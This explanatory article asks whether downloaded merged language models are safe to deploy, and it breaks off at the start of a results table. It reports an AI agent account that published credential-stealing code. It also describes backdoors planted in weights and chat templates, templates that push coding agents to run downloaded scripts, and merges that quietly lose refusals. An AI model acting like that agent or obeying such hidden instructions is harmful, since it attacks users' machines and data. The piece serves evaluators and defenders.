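# Is a Downloaded Merged Model Safe to Deploy? What Loading, File Checks and Behavioural Tests Can Show

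## What is a merged model, and what comes in the download?

A merged model is a language model made by combining the weights of two or more existing models, usually without further training. Most merges appear on Hugging Face, a website where companies, researchers and hobbyists publish models. Anyone who downloads one can confirm within minutes that it loads and answers fluently, and a scanner can search its files for malicious code. Whether the model is safe to deploy depends on how its weights make it behave, and the publisher may know no more about that than the person downloading it.

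### Weights, training and refusal

A language model takes in text cut into short pieces called tokens, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each possible next token. Its weights are the learned numbers that serve as multipliers in that arithmetic. A small model of the sort hobbyists merge has about seven billion weights, and nobody can open the file and point to the one that holds a given fact or rule.

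A base model is the result of the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a huge amount of text. It continues text competently but tends only weakly to behave like an assistant.

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the base model's weights and uses a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical questions, computer code or polite conversation. It typically changes the weights only a little, as Song and Zheng (2026) note in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. Merging is possible because the fine-tuned weights stay close to the base model's.

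Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful conduct. Developers show the model examples of good replies to harmful requests, or have people or other models rank its replies, and adjust the weights to make the preferred replies more likely.

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to help, for example when a user asks how to make a nerve agent. Refusals come from the same weights as every other answer, so an operation that changes the weights can also change refusals. Companies that run models as an online service often add filters around the model, and the download does not include those filters.

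### What the files contain

Hugging Face's page for *mergekit-ties-lhhtrme* shows an ordinary merge of 14.5 GB. Apart from one housekeeping file, the download consists of the following.

| File | Size | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Three `.safetensors` files | 4.89, 4.92 and 4.68 GB | The weights, split into parts |
| `model.safetensors.index.json` | 22.8 kB | An index of which part holds which block of weights |
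| `config.json` | 612 bytes | The architecture: the number of layers, their width and similar settings |
| `tokenizer.json`, `tokenizer.model`, `special_tokens_map.json` | 1.8 MB, 493 kB and 414 bytes | The vocabulary and the rules for cutting text into tokens |
| `tokenizer_config.json` | 996 bytes | Tokenizer settings; in many downloads, also the chat template |
| `README.md` | 1.24 kB | The model card |
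| `mergekit_config.yml` | 398 bytes | The merge recipe |

Together these files make up a checkpoint, which is one saved set of a model's weights plus the files needed to run it. The software on the user's machine builds an empty network with the shape given in the configuration and fills it with the weights. The tokenizer then converts the user's text into the numbers that the network takes as input, and with the wrong tokenizer, even good weights produce nonsense.

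The chat template is the text pattern that formats user messages and system messages (the operator's standing instructions) before the model processes them. It adds markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A model fine-tuned with one template may respond differently to the same question in another. The parent models, whose weights went into the merge, may have used different templates. MergeKit, the program used in the example above, does not merge configuration files, according to *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on a tool that extends it. The finished download commonly carries one parent's template, even if the other parent was trained with a different one.

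The model card is the publisher's description of the model, its uses and its limits. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found a card for 67% of them. On average, a parent model's card was about twice as long as the card of the model derived from it. The card in the example has room for perhaps two hundred words.

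Some downloads include a merge recipe, which lists the parent models, the merge method and its settings. This may be the most useful small file for an evaluator, because the merged model inherits its parents' training, but it is a text file that the publisher can edit. If the parents are still available and the method has no random step, anyone can rerun the recipe and compare the result with the published weights.

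### How the arithmetic works

Most merging methods start from the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the name task vector for this difference. Writing θ (theta) for the full list of a model's weights, the task vector of parent *i* is

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ_base

The subtraction runs position by position, as the definition in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) makes explicit: first weight minus first weight, second minus second, through all seven billion. The merged model is then

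θ_merged = θ_base + Σ λᵢτᵢ

The formula starts with the base weights and adds each parent's task vector, multiplied by a number λᵢ (lambda) that the person merging chooses. A λ of 1 adds all of a parent's change, and a λ of 0.5 adds half of it. A negative λ subtracts the change, which *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* presents as a way to remove unwanted behaviour such as toxic text. The choice of λ varies a good deal between methods. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), which merged up to twelve public fine-tuned checkpoints at a time, set λ at 1.0 for the plain formula and at 0.1 for the TIES method.

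Three weights are enough to show the calculation. Let the base model be (1.0, 0.5, −0.3), parent A (1.4, 0.7, −0.3) and parent B (1.2, −0.1, −0.4). Subtracting the base gives

τ_A = (0.4, 0.2, 0.0)

τ_B = (0.2, −0.6, −0.1)

With λ = 0.5 for both parents, the scaled changes add up to (0.3, −0.2, −0.05), and the merged model is (1.3, 0.3, −0.35).

Fine-tuning raised the second weight from 0.5 to 0.7 in parent A and lowered it to −0.1 in parent B. The merge sets it to 0.3, below the base model's value. If the increase in A helped make A refuse some kind of request, the merge has more than undone that increase, and no step of the calculation detects this.

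Four methods account for much of what a reader will meet in merge recipes.

**Linear averaging** takes the mean of the parents' weights at each position. For two parents, this is the same as setting both λs to 0.5 in the formula, so the example above is a linear average.

**SLERP** (spherical linear interpolation) treats each parent's weights as an arrow from the origin and moves along the arc between the two arrows. Moving in a straight line between their tips would make the resulting arrow slightly shorter. In practice, SLERP takes only two models at a time (Sigrist and Waldis, 2025, *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*).

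**TIES** is designed to stop the parents' changes from cancelling each other out. It first trims each task vector to its largest changes. Where the remaining changes to a weight have opposite signs, it picks the sign with the larger total magnitude and averages only the changes with that sign.

**DARE** randomly drops a share of each parent's changes and scales up the rest to keep the total change the same on average. If it drops half, it doubles the other half. People often apply TIES to the remaining changes, a combination labelled DARE-TIES in recipes.

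Applied to the same two parents, the methods give these results:

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Parent A | 1.40 | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| Parent B | 1.20 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| Linear average | 1.30 | 0.30 | −0.35 |
| SLERP, halfway | 1.35 | 0.31 | −0.36 |
| TIES, two largest changes kept per parent, λ = 1 | 1.30 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| DARE, half dropped, one possible draw, λ = 0.5 | 1.40 | −0.10 | −0.40 |

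Under TIES, the second weight comes entirely from parent B, whose change was larger. In the DARE row, the random draw dropped A's change to that weight and kept B's. The opposite draw would have made the weight 0.70, the same as in A. Two people can therefore merge the same parents and publish models with different weights, and test results for one may not hold for the other.

It is not obvious that adding up weights in this way should give a working model at all. For networks trained separately from scratch it usually fails, because the same position in two such networks can do unrelated jobs. Parents fine-tuned from one base keep their positions in correspondence and stay close together. Song and Zheng give a bound for the simple average of two such parents. Let the loss be a measure of a model's error on some chosen task. Under certain smoothness assumptions, the loss of the average exceeds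 the mean of the parents' losses by at most

(L/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L limits how sharply the loss can curve and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the parents. Close parents therefore merge well. But the standard of comparison is the parents' own average. If the chosen loss counted failures to refuse, one parent without safety training would raise that average before any merging took place.

The parents also need identical architectures. Even models with a shared base can be impossible to merge in practice if their tokenization differs, according to *MergeBench* (2025), a benchmark for merging methods. Another kind of merge, called "passthrough", stacks whole layers from several models into a larger one. It leaves the weights inside each layer unchanged, so the formula does not apply.

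### Why people merge, and how often

*Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024), which presents the program, gives mostly practical reasons for merging. Training a model from scratch is expensive, and repeated fine-tuning can erase earlier skills. Most teams also cannot collect the human preference data that developers use to make a model respond well. Merging avoids these problems, and the result costs no more to run than a single parent model. However, a hobbyist who could not obtain preference data before the merge also cannot repeat the safety training afterwards.

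People also merge models to combine their skills. Goddard and colleagues merged Meditron-7B, a medical model, with the chat version of Llama 2, both built on the same base. On a set of medical entrance-exam questions, the chat model scored 35.5%, Meditron 24.1% and their SLERP merge 36.9%. The merge also scored 48.0% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with the chat model's 46.4%. Such gains are not guaranteed. When Sigrist and Waldis merged a general assistant from the Qwen2.5 family with the family's mathematics and coding models, most merges scored between their two parent models, and the TIES and DARE-TIES versions often scored below both.

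MergeKit makes merging easy. The user writes a short recipe, and the program loads the parent models, matches their blocks of weights by name, applies the chosen rule and writes a new set of weight files. It holds only a few blocks in memory at once, so it runs on a laptop without a graphics processor.

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) published the most recent count of merged models in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*. They collected the records of 2,556,240 models on Hugging Face as of 3 February 2026 and traced how 685,139 of them were related. Of these, 14,455 (about 2%) were merges. The true number is probably higher, since the count depends on publishers declaring the parent models.

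### What nobody may have tested

The merge formula contains base weights, task vectors and multipliers, but no term for safety. The person merging can choose parent models that refuse harmful requests well and adjust λ to favour them, but only a test of the finished model can show whether this worked, and merging does not require one.

The web version of MergeKit makes it easy to publish a merged model. According to Goddard and colleagues, the user enters a recipe and the name of a destination on Hugging Face, then clicks a button, and the program uploads the finished model there. They describe no evaluation step between merging and uploading. Hugging Face's *mergekit community* page collects models that users have made this way, including the 14.5 GB example. On Hugging Face's *MergeFuel* page, a publisher known as Undi offers models intended only as ingredients for further merges. He says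 that "Running is tested" and that the models are not meant for use without modification, but the next person to merge them may not pass on that warning.

Some publishers test their merges, but often only for skill. None of the six benchmarks used to test the medical merge measured whether it still refused harmful requests.

A merge can lose refusals by accident, but a parent model may also carry a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone has planted in the weights and that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a topic or a date. For example, a model with a backdoor might write sound code for everyone except users who mention a particular company. Because a backdoor is stored in the weights like any other behaviour, a merged model can inherit it along with the parent's skills, even if the person merging doesn't know it exists.

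Evaluators commonly measure how a model handles harmful requests by its harmful-response rate, the share of those requests it complies with. Many papers call this the attack success rate or harmful score. A model that complies with 12 of 200 harmful requests has a rate of 6%. The rate covers only those 200 requests, so it does not reflect a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of them.

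## What do successful loading and a clean file scan show?

To load a model, a program reads a list of blocks of numbers, puts each block in its place in an empty network and checks that the sizes fit. This catches many kinds of damage to a file. It doesn't show whether a merge has made the model unsafe, because a merge changes only the numbers, and the program will accept almost any numbers. File checks, which examine the download's format, hash or signature or look for malicious code, don't show this either. They do protect the computer that runs the model, and testing the model's answers can't replace them, because malicious code could run before the test begins.

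### From file to working network

A checkpoint stores its weights in named tensors, each a grid of numbers with a fixed shape. A typical model with seven billion weights has about three hundred tensors.

The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of a header, which lists the tensors. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the documentation of the library that reads these files, each entry gives a tensor's name, number type, shape, and the positions where its data begins and ends. The library can then check that the data is the right size for the shape. A tensor of shape 1 × 16 × 256 holds 4,096 numbers, so at two bytes each its data must fill exactly 8,192 bytes. If the sizes don't match, or the file ends early, the library stops with an error. The usual cause is an interrupted download or a faulty export.

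The program then compares the names and shapes in the file with those the architecture requires. A wrong shape normally stops the model from loading. The mismatch can mean that the configuration file belongs to another model, or that someone merged parent models with vocabularies of different sizes and saved the wrong settings.

A tensor name missing from the file is easier to overlook. By default, Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running language models, fills the missing tensor with random values, prints a warning and continues loading. A missing tensor can be harmless, because some models use one tensor in two places and store it only once. In other cases, part of the network is left untrained. If that part is large, the output is gibberish and the user notices, but if it is small, the model may still write fluently, only somewhat worse. Someone who runs the model through a desktop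 program may never see the warning.

Copying the numbers is the step with the fewest checks. The program may convert them to another precision, but it does not test whether they are sensible. According to Hugging Face, a valid safetensors file may contain infinities or NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero).

The last step is a forward pass, which runs a piece of text through the whole network. NaN values tend to show up here, because any sum that includes one is itself NaN and the fault spreads to the output. The pass also fails if neighbouring layers have incompatible shapes or the machine runs out of memory. A successful pass shows that the network can complete its calculations, which a network with random weights can also do.

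Fluent answers are better evidence, because they show that training shaped most of the weights and that the tokenizer is at least roughly right. But a model can answer fluently and still have faults. For example, a tokenizer from a related model may match the correct one on ordinary words and differ only in a few special tokens, such as the one that marks the end of a turn. Every token number is still valid, so no error appears, but the model may keep generating text after its answer should have ended.

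The wrong chat template causes no error either, because a template produces text and the network can process any text. A merged model commonly carries the template of only one parent, so this fault is likely. It can also affect safety. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a mismatch between the training format and the format in use led models to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse.

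### Two files with the same header

Suppose a model has only two weights and can only refuse a request or comply with it. It receives each request as two numbers, multiplies each number by the matching weight, adds the results and refuses if the sum is positive. A harmful request is (1, 0) and a harmless one is (0, 1). File A holds the weights (1.5, −0.5) and file B holds (−1.5, 0.5).

| | Harmful request (1, 0) | Harmless request (0, 1) |
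|---|---|---|
| File A | Sum is 1.5: refuses | Sum is −0.5: complies |
| File B | Sum is −1.5: complies | Sum is 0.5: refuses |

File A behaves as a developer would want, and file B does exactly the opposite. Yet the two files have the same header, character for character:

`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,8]}}`

Each file's header describes one tensor called "w", which holds two 32-bit weights. Each file is 70 bytes long, with eight bytes for the header's length, 54 for the header and eight for the weights. The files differ in only two of their 560 bits, which record whether each weight is positive or negative. Both files load, complete a forward pass and pass every format check. Neither contains any code for a virus scanner to find.

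Merging them by linear averaging gives (0, 0). The sum is then zero for every request, never positive, so the merged model complies with everything. Its file is as well formed as the other two.

A stricter format check would not help, because telling file A from file B requires knowing that a positive sum leads to a refusal and that (1, 0) stands for a harmful request. With two weights, a person can work this out on paper. In a real model, refusal depends on billions of weights acting together, and the file format does not record which of them matter. Some researchers do search weights for signs of a backdoor, but this involves analysing the model's behaviour and inner workings, which ordinary file scanners do not do.

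### How a weight file can run code

PyTorch is the main library for training neural networks. Until safetensors became common, most people shared PyTorch models in a format called pickle, and many still do. These files usually have names ending in `.bin`, `.pt` or `.pkl`.

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file resembles a small program, and Python loads it by carrying out its instructions in order. Some instructions supply data, some import a function from a library on the user's machine, and one calls that function. These instructions normally rebuild the file's tensors, but an attacker can use them to run any command that the user could run.

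A model may work perfectly even after its file has run a hidden command during loading. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* shows a doctored file that prints a taunting message, after which its data still loads intact. If the command had silently copied passwords instead, the user would have seen only that the model loaded.

Other formats share pickle's problem. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, class seven of eight formats as unsafe, all but safetensors. Hugging Face's safetensors documentation marks three of those seven, H5, NumPy and ONNX, as safe. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as unsafe. In the ONNX attack that Casey and colleagues describe, the file only stores a harmful command as a note, and the victim must also run a script that reads and executes it. H5 files are more clearly unsafe because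 they can include a layer that wraps an arbitrary function.

An import scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them, picks out every function that the file would import, and compares these with lists of safe and dangerous functions. Weight files normally import functions that rebuild tensors, but they have no legitimate use for one that opens a system command line. The method depends on the quality of the lists. Hugging Face maintains its own on a best-effort basis and describes the scan as "not 100% foolproof".

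*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such scanners work. The eBay researchers built 170 pickle and PyTorch files and grouped renamed or altered copies of the same file into families. Of the families, 70 were malicious, 65 were benign and ten were broken files with no right answer. The researchers ran three free scanners on all 170 files.

| Scanner | Families with a verdict (of 135) | Malicious families caught (of 70) | Benign families flagged (of 65) |
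|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 135 | 70 | 60 |
| Fickling | 110 | 60 | 50 |
| ModelScan | 67 | 22 | 0 |

Every verdict ModelScan gave was correct, so it would get a perfect score on the usual measures of accuracy. But it gave no verdict on half of the labelled families, including 48 malicious ones. ModelAudit caught every malicious family but also flagged 92% of the benign ones. Those flags had a basis, because the benign files used custom loading instructions that could have run code but didn't. Running all three scanners together gave the same result as running ModelAudit alone.

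All the files were artificial, so the percentages may not apply to real downloads. The difference between a scan that found nothing and one that could not finish probably does apply, so a user who sees no warning should check which of the two happened.

A program can also restrict what a pickle file may do while it loads. *PickleBall* (2025) uses a library's source code to work out which functions a benign model needs, and blocks the rest. In its tests, it rejected every malicious model and loaded 79.8% of the benign ones. The paper also reports that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. Avoiding pickle altogether is simpler for a merged model. MergeKit can write safetensors, and a publisher who offers only a pickle file can usually produce a safetensors version.

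### Safetensors and its audit

A safetensors file contains a header in JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data, followed by raw numbers. The loading program reads the header as text and copies the numbers into memory without executing any instructions from the file.

A program that reads untrusted files can still have bugs itself. In 2023, Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI commissioned the security firm Trail of Bits to look for bugs in the Safetensors library. Two consultants spent a week on it that March. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings: none of high severity, three medium, three low, three informational and one undetermined.

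The most serious finding was that the library did not compare the header with the total length of the data, so anyone could attach a second file to the end of a valid one. This makes a polyglot, a file that different programs read as different things. One company's software might load a clean model from it while another's loads a doctored one. To demonstrate this, the auditors made their own report a polyglot that opens as a PDF and unpacks as a ZIP archive.

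The other two medium findings were a size calculation that could overflow and give a wrong answer, and too few tests with deliberately malformed files. Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten issues within weeks, and the library now refuses any file with extra data at the end. Hugging Face left one informational issue alone because PyTorch itself produces the empty tensors the auditors had questioned.

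Two of the fixes were only warnings. The tool that converts pickle files to safetensors has to open the pickle first, so it can run whatever code is inside. Hugging Face added a message asking the user to confirm. The converted file is safe to load, but the conversion may already have infected the machine that made it. The library also still does not check for NaN or infinite values, and Hugging Face only documented this.

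EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to code execution, though it adds that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. "Safe" in the title means safe for the computer that loads the file. Auditors of the library have no reason to examine what any particular model does.

The format has since become the default for sharing models on Hugging Face, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), which also announces that an independent foundation now governs it. Hugging Face is working with the PyTorch team to build safetensors into PyTorch. The header is limited to 100 MB so that a malformed file cannot exhaust the computer's memory. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, loading a safetensors file cannot run arbitrary code, but this assurance does not cover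 the other files in the same download.

### GGUF files and hidden passengers

People who run models on their own computers often use GGUF, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer, settings and chat template into one file. Most GGUF files hold quantised weights, which are stored at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. The company that trained a model typically releases it at full precision, and volunteers make the GGUF versions, so several people unknown to the user may have handled a merged model in this format.

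GGUF, like safetensors, stores numbers and has no instructions for rebuilding objects. But programs that load GGUF files, unlike the safetensors library, read only the parts listed in the header and ignore anything after the last tensor. A GGUF file can therefore contain extra data that affects neither loading nor the model's answers.

In November 2026, a security researcher's scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). Two came from an account called Mir2k and had Windows spyware appended to the weight file. The spyware could not start by itself, but a hidden instruction in the chat template made the model begin each answer with a command that would release it if the user copied and ran the command. Chatting with the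 model did no harm on its own, as the Russian press report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) explains.

Five repositories in 3.27 million is a very small share, though the count includes only those this scan could recognise. By 29 November, the five had been downloaded 2,807 times and Hugging Face had removed them all, according to 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*.

Mir2k uploaded the files first and switched on the template instruction later, on 26 November. An evaluator who tested the model before that date would have seen normal answers, but a colleague who downloaded it afterwards would have received a version with the instruction switched on.

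Düzgün also released a free tool that finds surplus bytes and suspicious templates without running the model. It can rebuild a clean GGUF file without changing the weights. The two Mir2k models were "uncensored", a label for models whose refusals have been reduced or removed. After cleaning, they would no longer threaten the user's passwords, but they would answer harmful requests just as before.

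### Code and templates outside the weights

Some repositories include Python files that define an unusual network design, and a line in `config.json` points the loading program to them. The `trust_remote_code` setting controls whether that code may run. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) describes circular trust, in which users rely on the platform's default settings, the platform relies on contributors to publish responsibly, and contributors rely on the platform to isolate and verify code.

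Most merges don't need `trust_remote_code`, because they combine models from well-known families such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and Transformers already contains the code for those. If a merge of two Mistral models loads only with the setting switched on, the publisher should explain why.

The format of the weights does not protect against malicious code published alongside them, as a case from November 2026 shows. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by JFrog, a software security company. An account run by an AI agent had published a supposed fine-tune of a small Llama model, together with Python files written to steal login details. For anyone who allowed custom code, the theft would have happened before the program read any weights. Five hours later the account published a second model, which had no weights,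 and Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Leaving the setting off is sound practice, but it has not always stopped custom code from running. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) describes three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image and video models. Each let a repository's code run without the user's permission, because the library checked for custom code at one moment and loaded it at another. Version 0.38.0 fixed the flaws in May 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, the researchers also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, the library that most language models use. An evaluator therefore needs an up-to-date library as well as the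 right setting.

Other attackers ask the user to run a script. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model and told users to start the model by running a supplied file, which installed software that stole data. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although the attackers had probably inflated that number. Investigators found the same kind of script in six more repositories, one of them with "Merged-GGUF" in its name. Download counts and convincing model cards are not evidence that a file is safe.

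The chat template is also a program outside the weights. It can contain conditions and loops, and it runs before every reply. It cannot act on the user's computer by itself, but it adds text to the model's input that the user never sees.

Fogel and colleagues tested an altered template on eighteen models from seven families. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted a hidden instruction to give subtly wrong answers. Factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the phrase was present, and they measured no loss of quality when it was absent. They call this a backdoor, although it leaves the weights unchanged.

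They then uploaded several of the altered models to Hugging Face. The platform's scanners searched for known malware, unsafe loading instructions, format-specific exploits and vulnerable program code, and flagged nothing. The scanners worked correctly, but none was built to interpret a template's meaning. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a popular program for running GGUF files, but neither committed to a fix.

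A template is readable text, so any user can easily extract it and compare it line by line with the original developer's version or, for a merged model, with the parents' versions. Publishers often change templates for good reasons, such as adding a standing instruction or support for tools, so a difference does not prove malice. But a condition that checks the user's message for a particular phrase deserves a close look.

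### What Hugging Face scans

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files. One of them, the antivirus program ClamAV, scans every file each time a publisher changes a repository, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. Hugging Face warned in its older page on pickle scanning that ClamAV did not detect pickle attacks, but Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has since announced that the program can find dangerous loading instructions in `.pt` and `.pkl` files.

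Hugging Face also lists the imports in each pickle file and shows the results of outside companies' scanners. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, that company's scanner analyses any code it finds in a model file to see whether it is malicious, because such code is often harmless. Protect AI's Guardian looks for exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Guardian.

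The scan results appear as badges beside the files. A file with no badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a missing warning does not mean the file passed. If every badge is green, several competent programs have looked for code that attacks computers and found none. A merge in safetensors format was likely to get this result anyway, because its weight files have no place for such code. Both toy files would have received green badges.

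### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a common type, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The two toy files differ in only two bits, but their hashes would look unrelated, and neither would show which file refuses harmful requests.

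Matching hashes show that two files are identical. How useful this is depends on where the reference hash came from. If the user copied it from the download page, a match rules out corruption during the download but not tampering, because an intruder who replaced the file could have replaced the hash as well.

Hashes are most useful for tying test results to a particular checkpoint. The evaluator records the hash of every file when testing, and the operator confirms before deployment that the files still match. This would have exposed the change in the Mir2k models. The record has to include small files such as the chat template. In a safetensors download, the template sits outside the weight files, so someone could rewrite it without changing their hashes.

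A publisher can use a private key to add a digital signature to a file. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the holder of the private key approved the file's exact bytes. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads, but notes that a signature guarantees where a file came from and does not guarantee that it is safe.

The difference is large for merges. A careful company's signature is useful evidence because the company knows how it trained the model. A hobbyist who signs a merge of four downloaded models vouches for having made the merge, but may know very little about the four models. Even a signature like that is rare for GGUF files, which, as Fogel and colleagues observe, circulate without signatures or any record of how they were built.

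### Rerunning the merge recipe

A merged model allows a stronger test of provenance than most models do. An evaluator who has the recipe and the parent models can rebuild it on a laptop and compare the result with the published weights. The same check on a base model would require repeating its training, which nobody outside a large company can do.

The evaluator downloads the exact versions of the parent models that the publisher used, runs the same version of MergeKit with the same settings and number precision, and subtracts the published tensors from the new ones. Linear averaging, SLERP and TIES use no randomness, so the differences should all be zero, apart from rounding in the last digit if the hardware differs.

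In the three-weight example from the previous section, the linear average of parents A and B was (1.30, 0.30, −0.35). If the published file contained (1.30, 0.10, −0.35), the second weight did not come from the stated recipe. The reason may be innocent. For example, the publisher may have fine-tuned the model a little after the merge or listed the wrong version of a parent. Even then, the recipe does not accurately describe the file, and the evaluator knows which tensor to ask about.

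DARE drops changes at random, so reproducing the merge also requires the seed, the starting number from which a computer calculates its "random" numbers. The same seed gives the same draws, at least with the same software and similar hardware. Without the seed, even a faithful rerun will differ from the published file in many places.

A partial check is still possible. Under the DARE settings of the earlier example, each parent's change to a weight either disappears or survives at a known size. For the second weight, with a base value of 0.50, parent A's change adds 0.20 if it survives and parent B's takes away 0.60. Only four results can occur:

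| Surviving changes | Second weight |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| A only | 0.70 |
| B only | −0.10 |
| Both | 0.10 |

No seed could make this recipe produce a published value of 0.30. A full model allows billions of such comparisons, so an undeclared change of any size would leave many impossible values. The check is weaker than an exact match because a dishonest publisher could choose among the four values instead of drawing them at random.

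When the comparison succeeds, the evaluator knows that these weights came from these parents by this method, and that nobody changed them afterwards. The publisher's honesty then matters much less, because the evaluator can deploy their own copy. The parents matter as much as before. If one of them lacks safety training or contains a backdoor, the rerun reproduces the consequences. If a parent is itself a merge, as many are, the evaluator has to repeat the exercise for that parent, and for any merges among its own parents, until they reach models whose developers are willing to account for their training.

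### Why file checks still come first

File checks still matter because a behavioural evaluation needs a running model, and malicious code in a pickle file or a custom Python file runs while the model is loading. The attacker may have the evaluator's passwords before any test produces a result.

Some tests can be dangerous to run. Three of the five repositories that Düzgün found targeted coding agents, models with permission to run commands on a computer. When a user's message contained a chosen phrase, the template added an instruction for the agent to download and run a script. An evaluator who gave such a model a terminal to test its behaviour could have triggered the attack.

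It is therefore sensible for the evaluator to choose the safetensors version where one exists, check that the scans have finished, leave custom code switched off, read the chat template and record the hashes, and then to run the model for the first time on a machine with no passwords and no network connection. After that, the file is much less likely to compromise the machine it runs on, and the evaluator can start examining how the model behaves.

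| Check | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Header and size checks | Is the file complete and well formed? | What do the numbers make the model do? |
| Matching of names and shapes | Does every tensor fit the stated architecture? | Do the tokenizer and chat template belong to this model? |
| Forward pass and a few fluent replies | Does the network compute, and did training shape most of it? | Which requests does the model refuse? |
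| Malware and import scans | Do the files contain code that the scanners recognise as dangerous? | Did every scan finish, and is there code of a new kind? |
| Use of safetensors for the weights | Can the weight file run code when it loads? | Can any other file in the download do so? |
| Review of custom code | What will the repository's own programs do on the host machine? | How will the model answer? |
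| Comparison of the chat template with the parents' | Has anyone altered the text that surrounds each message? | Does the template suit the merged weights? |
| Hash | Is this the same file that someone examined earlier? | Was that file safe? |
| Signature | Who published these exact bytes? | Does the publisher know how the model behaves? |
| Rerun of the merge recipe | Did these weights come from the stated parents by the stated method? | Are the parents safe, and is their combination? |

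## How can merging change a model's safety when nobody intends it?

Fine-tuning a model for a skill often also changes which requests it refuses, and the merge formula scales both changes together. Someone who raises a parent model's share to gain a little medical accuracy can end up with a merged model that refuses fewer harmful requests, without noticing. In published tests, some merged models gave harmful answers to about half of the unsafe prompts, while others refused them all.

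A one-dimensional illustration shows the mechanism. Suppose a single number, the refusal score, decides how a model answers one particular harmful request. The model refuses if the score is positive and complies if it is negative. The base of the merge is a safety-trained chat model with a score of +2. The task vector of an expert parent, say a medical model, shifts the score by −3, so the expert itself scores −1 and complies. The merged model's score is

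2 − 3λ

The score is +0.5 at λ = 0.5, where the merged model still refuses, and −0.4 at λ = 0.8, where it complies. The behaviour switches at λ = 2/3 without any error or warning. The model merged at 0.8 may even answer medical questions slightly better.

This is a simplification. A real model has no single refusal score, and its behaviour may not change in a straight line as λ grows. Scores also vary between requests. A more innocently worded version of the same request might score only +1 in the chat model, so at λ = 0.5 the merge would comply with it (1 − 1.5 = −0.5) while still refusing the blunt version. Researchers therefore measure safety as a percentage over many requests.

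### Merging a safe model with a less safe one

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) were, to their knowledge, the first to evaluate the safety of merged models. They combined public models with MergeKit and gave each merged model 1,733 unsafe prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled for harm. Llama Guard 2, a model from Meta, classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

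One of their pairs was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model, and OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical model. Llama 3 gave safe answers to 97.9% of the prompts and OpenBioLLM to 48.3%. Another pair was the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct and MAmmoTH-2-7B, a science and mathematics model. The chat model was the base in the merge formula for both pairs.

They chose the merge settings in three ways. A grid search tried many combinations and kept the one with the best accuracy in the expert's field. An evolutionary search started from random settings, kept those that did best on sample questions from that field, and tried new settings close to them. The third was the same evolutionary search with safety examples added to the sample questions. The results below use TIES as the merge method.

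| Model | Safe answers, Llama 3 + OpenBioLLM | Biology accuracy | Safe answers, Mistral + MAmmoTH | Science accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
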